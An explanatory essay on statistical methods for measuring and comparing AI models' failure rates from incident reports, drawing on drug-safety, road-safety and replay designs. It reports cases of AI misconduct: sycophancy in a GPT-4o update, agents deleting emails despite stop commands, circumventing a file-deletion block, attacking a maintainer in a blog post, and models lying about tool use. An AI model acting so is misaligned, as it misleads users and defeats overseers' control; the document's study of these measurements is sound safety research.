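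Drug safety analysts reduce this problem by choosing a narrower comparison group, such as other drugs for the same illness. An analyst of AI incidents could compare companion chatbots only with each other, or calculate the ratio separately for teenagers if the reports record age. This helps only with differences that the reports record, which is one reason to compare the same users under different models.

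### From drugs to AI

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports. Such an analysis would require many individual reports sorted by a consistent list of harms, but AI incident databases mostly cover newsworthy events.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a closer equivalent to drug reporting. People would report bad experiences with a specific AI system to an organisation that pools the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

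Informal reports have exposed a faulty model at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Users could see the problem without usage figures because they could compare the new version with the one they had used days before.

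But this fault was unusually easy to spot. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, affected people of all kinds and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Some of the posts came from people who were deliberately trying to provoke a bad answer. A failure that affects a small group of users and isn't funny or alarming might never attract enough posts for anyone to notice.

### Testing reports as they arrive

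A regulator who recalculates a ratio every week will eventually get a high value by chance, even for a safe product. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts statistical tests that remain valid however often the analyst checks the data. An analyst uses them on one system at a time to check whether some group of users suffers more harm than the rest. The analyst can define groups by age or sex, or by something like the batch of medicine a patient received. For an AI product, the groups could be users of different model versions.

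For each group, the analyst compares its share of the reports, μ, with its share of all users, μ⁰. The null hypothesis is that μ is below βμ⁰, and the alternative is that μ is above it. The analyst chooses β, which sets how overrepresented a group must be to cause concern. With β = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users has to account for more than 20% of reports. So the method needs some usage data, but only each group's share of users, not the total number of users.

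Dai and colleagues give two kinds of stopping rule, one of which counts the reports from the group. Under the null hypothesis, at most tβμ⁰ of the first t reports come from the group on average. The analyst raises an alarm when the actual count exceeds this by a margin that grows slightly faster than the square root of t, to allow for the repeated checks.

The other rule works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets before each report that it will come from the group. Each report multiplies the money by:

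1 + λ(X − βμ⁰)

Here X is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. For the group with 10% of users and β = 2, with a bet of 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the money stays level on average. If it sends 40%, the money grows and would typically reach $290 after about 80 reports. In the actual method, the bet changes as evidence comes in.

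The alarm level is the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a risk of 10%, that is $290. If the null hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches 290 times its starting value to at most 1 in 290. The chance of a false alarm in at least one of the 29 groups is then at most 1 in 10, even if the analyst checks after every report for years. This calculation assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same distribution, though Dai and colleagues say the tests can be adapted to looser assumptions.

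The guarantee covers only a group's overrepresentation among reports. A conclusion about harm needs a further assumption about who reports. Suppose that the number of reports per actual harm is at most b times as high in the group as among users overall. An alarm then implies that the group's risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But the reports don't reveal b. If b could be as high as 2, the minimum would fall to 0.875 times the average, and the alarm would not show that the group's risk is above average.

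### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk.

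This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and selected only myocarditis reports. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, by multiplying the share for each age band by the share for each sex. They justified β = 2 by assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the population's average rate of reporting. Under that assumption, an alarm shows only that some members of the group really had myocarditis, not that the group's risk was dangerously high.

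The second trial used records of about 183,000 applicants to three large US mortgage lenders in 2019. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No complaints database existed, so the researchers simulated one under three assumptions about who would complain. In the first, people with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In the second, everyone who was refused reported it. In the third, people with the weakest finances, who had the least reason to complain, were the most likely to report a refusal.

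With β = 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638, 519 and 403 reports respectively to raise its first alarm. The groups it flagged first faced 1.65 to 1.70 times the average risk, even when most of the complaints were unjustified. Misleading complaints made the alarm come sooner, so a fast alarm does not by itself indicate a serious problem.

A quicker but less rigorous version of the counting test did worse. With β = 1.6 and mostly unjustified complaints, it flagged groups whose mean risk was only 1.05 times the average. The theory allows this result, because the group most eager to report in that simulation filed 2.7 times as many reports per genuine harm as applicants overall (b = 2.7). At that value of b, an alarm at β = 1.6 guarantees only that a group's risk is at least about 0.6 times the average. Stricter thresholds also need far more data. When healthy applicants were the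 most likely to complain, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the betting test's average wait from 638 reports to more than 16,000.

These methods could work well for an AI company or regulator that collected complaints about one product and knew roughly who used it. They would not work on today's incident databases, and Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of one-off accidents. The methods would also miss a model that harmed every group of users equally, since each group's share of the reports would match its share of the users.

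### Counting incidents on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected reports of AI behaviour on a large scale without waiting for a formal reporting system. They searched the social network X for posts sharing evidence of AI systems *scheming*, which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, so many of their cases involve no concealment.

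The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of these, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

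In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, a coding agent that was barred from deleting files found a way around the block.

The number of incidents rose much faster than two benchmarks that Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose for comparison:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
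| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |

The daily average rose from 2 incidents to 10, which chance can't explain. Classification errors are also an unlikely cause, since the same model scored every month's posts. Its scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, although this check used only 52 posts. The total number of incidents is less certain, because 516 of the 698 received a 5, the lowest score that counted, and a slightly stricter cutoff would have excluded them.

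The benchmarks help rule out the explanation that people were simply posting more about AI. Incidents grew from about 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed the first filter. This is much like a proportional reporting ratio of 3 that compares two periods instead of two models, so a general increase in talk about AI misbehaviour cancels out.

Comparing incidents with either benchmark does not correct for growth in use, because both benchmarks count posts rather than agent runs. Suppose people gave agents 4.9 times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, while the agents' propensity to misbehave and the chance of someone reporting it stayed the same. Incidents would rise from 65 to 319. Posts about AI scheming in general could still rise by only 1.7 times, since many come from people reacting to news or making jokes, who may never have run an agent. A benchmark for propensity would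 have to count agent runs, ideally of similar kinds. The evidence in posts may also have improved, if more users learned to attach a convincing screenshot.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the fivefold rise in reports coincided with the release of several widely used agent products, including OpenClaw in November 2025 and new versions of OpenAI's Codex in December and February. They list wider adoption of agents, more capable models, changes in reporting and changes in propensity as plausible causes. They also say their method can't reliably track propensity over time, because that would require knowing how many times a model could have schemed but did not. The rise is therefore good evidence that more people are encountering and documenting scheming, but very weak evidence that any given model has become more likely to scheme.

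Individual cases can be better evidence about a model than the trend is. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for such an attack. This makes a hostile user a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how often the model would do this.

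The same data might support a disproportionality analysis. The researchers grouped posts by AI product and type of action, such as deleting data, to find duplicates. A two-by-two table requires the same two variables. With that table, an analyst could check whether deletions make up an unusually large share of one coding agent's incidents. Comparing coding agents only with each other would matter, because a chatbot without access to files can't delete them.

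The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure. Eastern Eye (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far and says that software developers posted most of the cases. Models popular with programmers are therefore probably overrepresented in the data.

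If the observatory still counts incidents the same way, June had about half as many as the original study's final month, and July returned to the level of that final month. Steadily worsening models would not produce this pattern. New products, bursts of publicity and changes in what people post seem at least as likely to explain it.

News coverage of these figures has added to the incident data. The OECD's monitor recorded a story about July's total as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

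## Comparing the same users under different models

Someone who enjoys provoking chatbots will probably keep doing so after the company replaces the model. If that person gets more harmful answers from the new model than from the old one, the increase can't be due to a difference between two groups of users. Some researchers therefore argue that a well-designed comparison doesn't need usage totals. Designs for such comparisons come mainly from medicine and road safety, where researchers often have records of the people who were harmed but not of everyone at risk.

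### Each user as their own control

The *self-controlled case series* compares different periods in the same person's life. Farrington derived the method in *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* (1995) to estimate how much more often an illness occurs soon after vaccination than at other times, using data only on people who fell ill. The method grew out of research on meningitis after the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella). Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues recall in *The self-controlled case series method* (2005) that the researchers had hospital records of sick children but no precise denominators, and did not know exactly which population the children came from.

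Whitaker and colleagues analyse the records of ten children in Oxford who developed viral meningitis in their second year of life. The suspected danger period ran from 15 to 35 days after vaccination, and nine of the children had one during that year. Five of those nine developed meningitis within the danger period, although its 21 days make up only about 6% of a year. Before adjusting for age, meningitis was about 20 times as frequent in the danger period as on other days. But the disease was also more common in the first half of that year, when all nine children had their danger period. Adjusting for age lowers the ratio to 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 48.

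To apply the method to AI, an analyst would treat time on a new model as the danger period. Suppose that user i has reported failures at a rate of r_i per week on the old model and ρ × r_i on the new one, and spends a weeks on the old model and b weeks on the new. The chance that any one of this user's failures happened on the new model is:

ρ r_i b / (r_i a + ρ r_i b) = ρb / (a + ρb)

The user's own rate, r_i, drops out. It contains everything about the person that stays constant, such as how hostile or vulnerable they are, how much they use chatbots and how readily they report problems. A user who causes a hundred times as many failures as average does so on both models. The analyst needs no data on people who never had a failure.

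In an invented example, a group of users each spent 20 weeks on the old model and then 10 weeks on the new one. Together they reported 20 failures on the old model and 30 on the new. The rate rose from one failure a week to three, a ratio of 3 with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.3.

Now suppose these people used the chatbot twice as much each week after the switch. Ten weeks on the new model then involve as much use as twenty on the old, and the ratio falls to 30/20 = 1.5. The interval becomes 0.85 to 2.6, so the two models may be equally safe. This design still requires knowing how each person's use changed, though not how many people use each model. Users who report failures could perhaps supply that information from their chat histories.

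The ratio also gives most weight to the people with the most failures. If hostile users caused 90% of the failures on the old model, and the new model fails three times as often for them but no more often for anyone else, the overall ratio will be 2.8. Whitaker and colleagues show how to estimate separate ratios for different kinds of people, which would reveal this difference.

### Reactions, time and the choice of cases

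The most important limitation, according to Whitaker and colleagues, is that an event must not affect the person's later exposure. Their example is oral polio vaccine and a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. In the two weeks before the third dose, the obstruction was only 18% as frequent as at other times, probably because sick babies got the vaccine only after they recovered. Counting those two weeks as part of the baseline made it too low and raised the estimated ratio for the third and fourth weeks after the dose from 1.91 to 2.14.

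Chatbot users can react much faster, since someone who gets a bad answer can change models the same afternoon. If failures drive people from the old model to the new one, failures cluster just before the switch and the new model looks safer than it is. If people try the new model and leave after the first failure, it looks worse than it is, because their time on it is short and always ends with a failure. Analysts can treat the days before a switch as a separate period, as Whitaker and colleagues do for the polio vaccine. That works if the effect is a brief delay, but not if users leave for good.

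If a company moves everybody to the new model on the same day, comparing the same users before and after the switch cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of anything else that changed over that time.

The date can matter even if people's habits stay the same, because their standards may rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. They looked only at pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. It rose just as quickly among votes from the same person, or at least the same internet address.

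Chatbot Arena votes aren't incident reports, but a drift of that size would matter in the invented example. The midpoint of the period on the new model comes 15 weeks after that of the old one, long enough for the share of "both are bad" votes to grow by about 6 points, or roughly 35%. If people's readiness to report failures grew as fast, the ratio of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.1.

Chen and colleagues corrected for the monthly drift by estimating it from other unchanged models and subtracting it from each model's own trend. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An analyst of failure reports could make a similar correction with data from users who stayed on an old model throughout.

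The cases have to come from a systematic source. Whitaker and colleagues rule out haphazard collections and recommend sources such as hospital admission lists. News-based incident databases are not systematic enough, because journalists may pay more attention to a new model than to the one it replaced. A company's complete log of complaints would be closer to what the method requires.

The analyst must also know when each user changed models, which is difficult because the model may change even if the user never touches the settings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found that chatbot behaviour changed dramatically between mid-August and early October, even through the same interface.

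### Looking back from the failure

Maclure proposed a related method, the *case-crossover design*, in 1991. It takes people who had a harmful event and compares each person's exposure just before the event with their exposure at an earlier time. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* describes a well-known application, in which researchers asked whether heart attacks were more likely in the hour after vigorous exercise than at other times. Maclure and Mittleman (2000) concluded from the first decade of such studies that the design works best when the exposure comes and goes, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is sudden.

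Programmers who alternate between two coding agents roughly fit that description. Suppose an analyst collects cases in which an agent deleted files by mistake, and notes which agent the programmer was using at the time and which one at the same hour a week earlier. Cases with the same agent both times don't help compare the two. Among the rest, 40 programmers were using agent A at the time of the deletion and agent B a week earlier, and for 20 the reverse was true. The ratio is 2, so A looks twice as likely as B to delete files by mistake.

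Comparing the same programmers under both agents controls for their own habits, but not for their reasons for picking an agent on a particular day. If they save A for long and risky jobs, the ratio could be 2 even though A is no worse than B at the same job.

The ratio is distorted even more if people move from an old model to a new one and never go back. Every informative case then has the new model at the time of the failure and the old one earlier, so the ratio is infinite however safe the new model is. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* mentions the same problem with newly marketed drugs. *Medication safety research by observational study design* explains the *case-time-control* design, which corrects for the trend by also sampling people who had no event. If these people moved towards agent A at a ratio of 1.5 over the same week,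 the programmers' ratio of 2 would fall to about 1.3.

### Innocent drivers as a measure of traffic

Road safety researchers often want to compare groups of drivers but don't know how far each group drives. They use a method called *quasi-induced exposure*, which treats the drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes as a sample of everyone on the road. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* defines a group's crash risk as its share of at-fault drivers divided by its share of drivers not at fault. If teenagers make up 12% of at-fault drivers and 6% of drivers not at fault, their ratio is 2.

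This works only if innocent drivers are a fair sample of traffic. Researchers usually check this against three-vehicle crashes, where they expect the innocent drivers to be closer to a random sample. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* makes this comparison using about 90,000 two-vehicle and 9,000 three-vehicle crashes. Another check, from *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data*, is whether the mix of innocent drivers is the same whichever group of drivers hit them.

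The method already has one application to AI. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) applied it to rear-end crashes involving self-driving cars in the United States, using the struck cars, those in front, to measure exposure. In ordinary traffic, the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. For self-driving cars in crashes above a set level of severity, it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). When Jang left out the dominant operator, the ratio hardly changed, at 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45.

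Self-driving cars may be hit more often because of how they drive, for example if they brake abruptly, and this would make them look better than they are at avoiding the car ahead. Jang doubts this, because 52% of the self-driving cars were stationary at impact, against 65% of human-driven cars in the same kind of crash. This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes hard may still be moving when it is hit. But abrupt braking would have to make self-driving cars about eight times as likely to be hit, for the same amount of driving, to explain their whole apparent advantage.

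Nobody appears to have tried quasi-induced exposure on chatbots or software agents, so any such use is an extrapolation. It would need a kind of event that the model does not cause and that affects users in proportion to how much they use the model. One candidate is an outage at an outside service that many agents rely on, such as a code-hosting site. Suppose agents running model A account for 30% of reported interruptions from such outages but 60% of reported file deletions, while the other models account for the remaining 70% and 40%. Model A then deletes files at (60/30)/(40/70) = 3.5 times the rate of the others.

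The arithmetic is the same as for the reporting odds ratio, but the comparison events now stand in for usage instead of other failures, so a model that was bad at everything would no longer look normal. But the analyst has to assume that the likelihood of reporting an outage relative to a deletion is the same for users of every model, and that the interrupted tasks resemble the ones where files went missing. An agent that contacts the website more often than its rivals would also run into more outages. This would inflate the estimate of its usage and make it look safer than it is, as with the car that brakes too hard.

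### Updates as natural experiments

When a company replaces a model overnight, its users are mostly the same people with the same problems as the day before, so an analyst can compare the two models using an *interrupted time series*. The analyst measures the level and trend of failures before the update, projects them forward, and looks for a jump at the date of the change. Slow changes, such as the arrival of less experienced users, can't produce a sudden jump.

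*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that sent the same political questions to five chatbots every day. In late September, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot. In a single step, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions almost tripled in length and its judgements became more cautious. Because the questions never changed, users' behaviour could not have been the cause.

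Real users may change what they type when they get a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into stable ways of phrasing requests by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, but after the switch their phrasing varied about as much as a newcomer's. A jump in failures after a model change could therefore come partly from users experimenting with their phrasing.

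Users may react less to a model change if they don't notice it. In an online experiment with a tool that suggests matches, *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) found that people could not reliably tell which of two models they were using, and those who believed the model had switched behaved much as before. Even so, people with the newer model spent longer thinking about some of its suggestions. Unannounced updates probably give cleaner evidence than publicised ones, but a better model can change users' behaviour even when they don't know they have it.

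A news story or a school holiday in the same week as the update can also cause a jump in complaints. *Difference-in-differences* deals with this by adding a comparison group that has not yet switched. Suppose weekly complaints rise from 20 to 60 among users who have the new model and from 20 to 30 among an equally large group still on the old one. Complaints tripled in the first group and rose by a factor of 1.5 in the second, so the increase was twice as large among users who switched. The method is valid only if complaints in the two groups were following the same trend before the update. It also needs a phased rollout, like the one Mistral began for its free and paid accounts on 14 September. The comparison is much less reliable if the first users to switch are volunteers who like to push new models to their limits.

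A *randomised release*, usually called an A/B test, assigns users to the old or new model at random, so both groups contain about the same share of hostile users, teenagers and people in crisis. To compare the models, the analyst needs only the number of people and the number of failures in each group.

Detecting rare failures requires very large groups, however. Suppose one user in 100,000 experiences a certain failure each week and the new model doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 25 failures in one group and 50 in the other. A one-week test would therefore need about 2.5 million people in each group.

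### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering went through several of these checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the results of each.

Before launch, the model generally did well on the company's offline tests, which use prepared questions to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, but this model also reinforced the doubts and anger of ordinary people. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

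OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Randomisation can make such a comparison fair, but approval is still not a good measure of safety, because people often enjoy flattery and may well rate a more sycophantic model higher. The test also relied partly on the same kind of feedback used to train the model. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this update, and believes they probably amplified the sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

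The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

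This sequence is close to an ideal interrupted time series because the model changed and changed back within five days, and the user base is very unlikely to have changed much in that time. OpenAI says it did not proactively announce the update, so the first complaints are less likely to have come from users who had been told to expect something new. If complaints about flattery rose after Friday and stopped after Tuesday, the model would be the obvious explanation.

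But OpenAI's account contains no daily counts of complaints, and publicity makes the later ones hard to interpret. On 30 April the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the fault a big story and said he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. By then people were looking for flattery, and many would have posted examples they would have ignored a week earlier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so if only one in a million posted an example, there would be 500 posts. The early complaints were good evidence that something had changed, but the number of posts at the height of the story is weak evidence of how often the model flattered people.

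### Outcomes the update could not have changed

A *negative control* can show whether publicity is distorting the data. Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026) explain the idea for drugs and vaccines in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*. The analyst picks a second outcome that the exposure can't cause but that the same biases would affect. If that outcome also appears to rise after the exposure, something is wrong with the comparison.

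One example is myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. Public awareness probably led doctors to detect mild cases soon after a dose, when they would have missed similar cases before it. Another is seizures with fever after flu vaccination, since parents may watch a child more closely after the injection. Seizures 8 to 14 days later come too late for the vaccine to be a plausible cause, but parents may still be watching closely, so an excess in that week would point to closer watching.

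For the GPT-4o update, an analyst could have counted complaints about billing or failed logins, which a change in the model's personality could not affect. If these doubled too, people were complaining more in general. Complaints about flattery from chatbots that had not changed that week would be a better control, because news stories about sycophancy would prompt more of those too. Trang and colleagues recommend a control that people are about as likely to notice and report as the outcome of interest.

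Suppose flattery complaints had risen tenfold for GPT-4o and threefold for the unchanged chatbots. Dividing 10 by 3 and attributing the remaining factor of 3.3 to the model assumes that publicity affected both equally, but the headlines were about ChatGPT. Trang and colleagues warn that a negative control can't measure the size of a bias without such extra assumptions. A flat control doesn't prove there is no bias either, since two biases may cancel out or the numbers may be too small to detect one.

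### Choice, changed use and publicity

The designs have different weaknesses when users pick their own model, use it differently, or report more after a news story.

| Design | Users choose their model | Use changes with the model | Publicity increases reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-controlled case series | Stable traits cancel, but switching because of a failure causes bias | Biased unless the analyst knows how each person's use changed | Biased if the news breaks after the switch |
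| Case-crossover | Biased if people pick a model to suit the task | Biased | Biased if the news concerns one model |
| Quasi-induced exposure | Works if the model's innocent events come from the same users and tasks as its failures | Works if innocent events rise in step with use | Biased if people report more failures but not more innocent events |
| Interrupted time series | No bias if the company moves everyone at once | A sudden change in use looks like a change in the model | Biased if the news breaks around the update |
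| Difference-in-differences | Biased if keen users switch first and were already on a different trend | Biased | Cancels if both groups respond equally |
| Randomised release | No bias | Part of the measured effect | Cancels if users don't know which version they have |

Negative controls can reveal some of the bias from publicity, and random assignment removes the bias from users choosing their own model. Changes in use are harder to handle because the model itself may cause them. If people find a new chatbot easier to talk to, more of them will confide suicidal thoughts in it, and failures per user could rise even if the model is safer and its release is randomised.

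Anyone deciding whether to release the model should count that increase, because the release would cause real extra harm. Measuring the model's propensity requires excluding the increase by holding the conversations constant, for instance by giving both models the same recorded inputs.

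## The view that the model must be tested on the same user inputs

The most direct way to find out whether another model would have failed is to give it the same conversation. If a chatbot drafted a threatening letter when a user asked for one, an analyst can send the recorded request to a second chatbot and see whether it refuses. Over a large sample of conversations, any difference in failures beyond chance must come from the models or from how the analyst runs and grades them, because the users' words are identical. The analyst doesn't need to know how many people use each model or how many failures are reported, because a grader checks every response the test produces.

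In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI argues that replaying recorded tasks lets it estimate two models' relative propensities without the confounding that affects rates in real use. Those rates are confounded when the models differ in their users and tasks as well as in their behaviour. The strongest form of this view is that even perfect records of every failure and conversation would not be enough to compare models, because they can't show what a different model would have done.

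### The standardised rate

A standardised rate is the failure rate that a model would have on one fixed mix of contexts:

Standardised rate of m = Σ_x q*(x) p_m(x)

As before, p_m(x) is the model's propensity to fail in context x. q*(x) is the share of context x in a mix of contexts that the analyst chooses and applies to every model. A crude rate uses each model's own mix instead.

Models A and B, the invented pair with equal propensities, had crude rates of about 2 and 11 failures per million conversations. On any fixed mix, the difference vanishes:

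| Fixed mix | Hostile share | A's failures per million | B's failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users | 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both models' users combined | 0.18% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B's users | 1% | 11.0 | 11.0 |

A standardised rate still depends on the mix of conversations, so it means little unless the analyst states which mix it refers to. The choice of mix can even change which model looks safer. Suppose a third model, C, fails half as often as A in ordinary conversations but twice as often in hostile ones. With A's users, C has 2.5 failures per million and A has 2.0. If only 0.01% of conversations were hostile, C would have 0.7 and A 1.1. C has the lower rate whenever fewer than about 1 in 2,000 conversations are hostile. Which model is better therefore depends partly on whose use the analyst cares about, and that question cannot be answered with data on propensity.

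An analyst with detailed records could calculate standardised rates by sorting real conversations into contexts, measuring each model's failure rate in each context, and weighting those rates by the same mix of contexts for every model. This corrects only for differences that the categories capture. If model B's hostile users are more skilled than model A's, B will still look worse within the "hostile" category. Replay avoids this problem by running every model on the same recorded conversations, so no categories are needed.

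### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses replay to forecast the behaviour of a model before launch. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, with identifying details removed, and discard the rest.
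2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, label the replies. The share it labels as failures is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

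Step 4 produces a standardised rate, with the current model's traffic as the fixed mix. This rate works as a forecast only if people will use the new model in much the same way as the current one.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

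The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before the launch. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after the launch, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

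Simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously drawn bad replies from its models. Across three launches, kinds of failure covered by both methods became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

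Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models failed on any of those prompts, so the prompts couldn't show a difference between models in either direction. Without these three cases, simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. Simulation would still have an advantage, but a small one given that there are only ten cases.

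Every model gets the same challenging prompts, so this test also holds user inputs constant, but the way those prompts are chosen can bias the results. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one about 1% of the time, although the two are equally safe. A random sample of conversations doesn't have this bias.

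OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts of exact rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of failure at three launches, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

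This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of failure are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption of no change. Overall it didn't. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, which means that randomly swapping the two methods' scores would favour simulation at least as much about two times in three). A few examples show how uneven the forecasts were:

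| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation was very useful for lies about tools, which became three times as common. For made-up facts, the old rate would have been a much better guide than simulation, and failures this common have a large effect on the average score. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 268 because of a copying mistake, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

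The largest forecast error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, which implied that the problem would almost disappear. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and triple the earlier rate. Yet the same behaviour had provided the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that auditing the simulated replies would have exposed it before launch.

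Simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favours simulation, because assuming no change is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. The split also can't be made before a launch, when nobody knows which categories will change that much.

### Changed inputs and an unrealistic test

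A forecast can fail even if replay compares the models correctly. People may use the new model differently, or the test may not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by measuring GPT-5.4 in three ways:

- replayed on the openings of conversations with GPT-5.2, which gives the forecast
- replayed on the openings of conversations with GPT-5.4 itself
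- in real use

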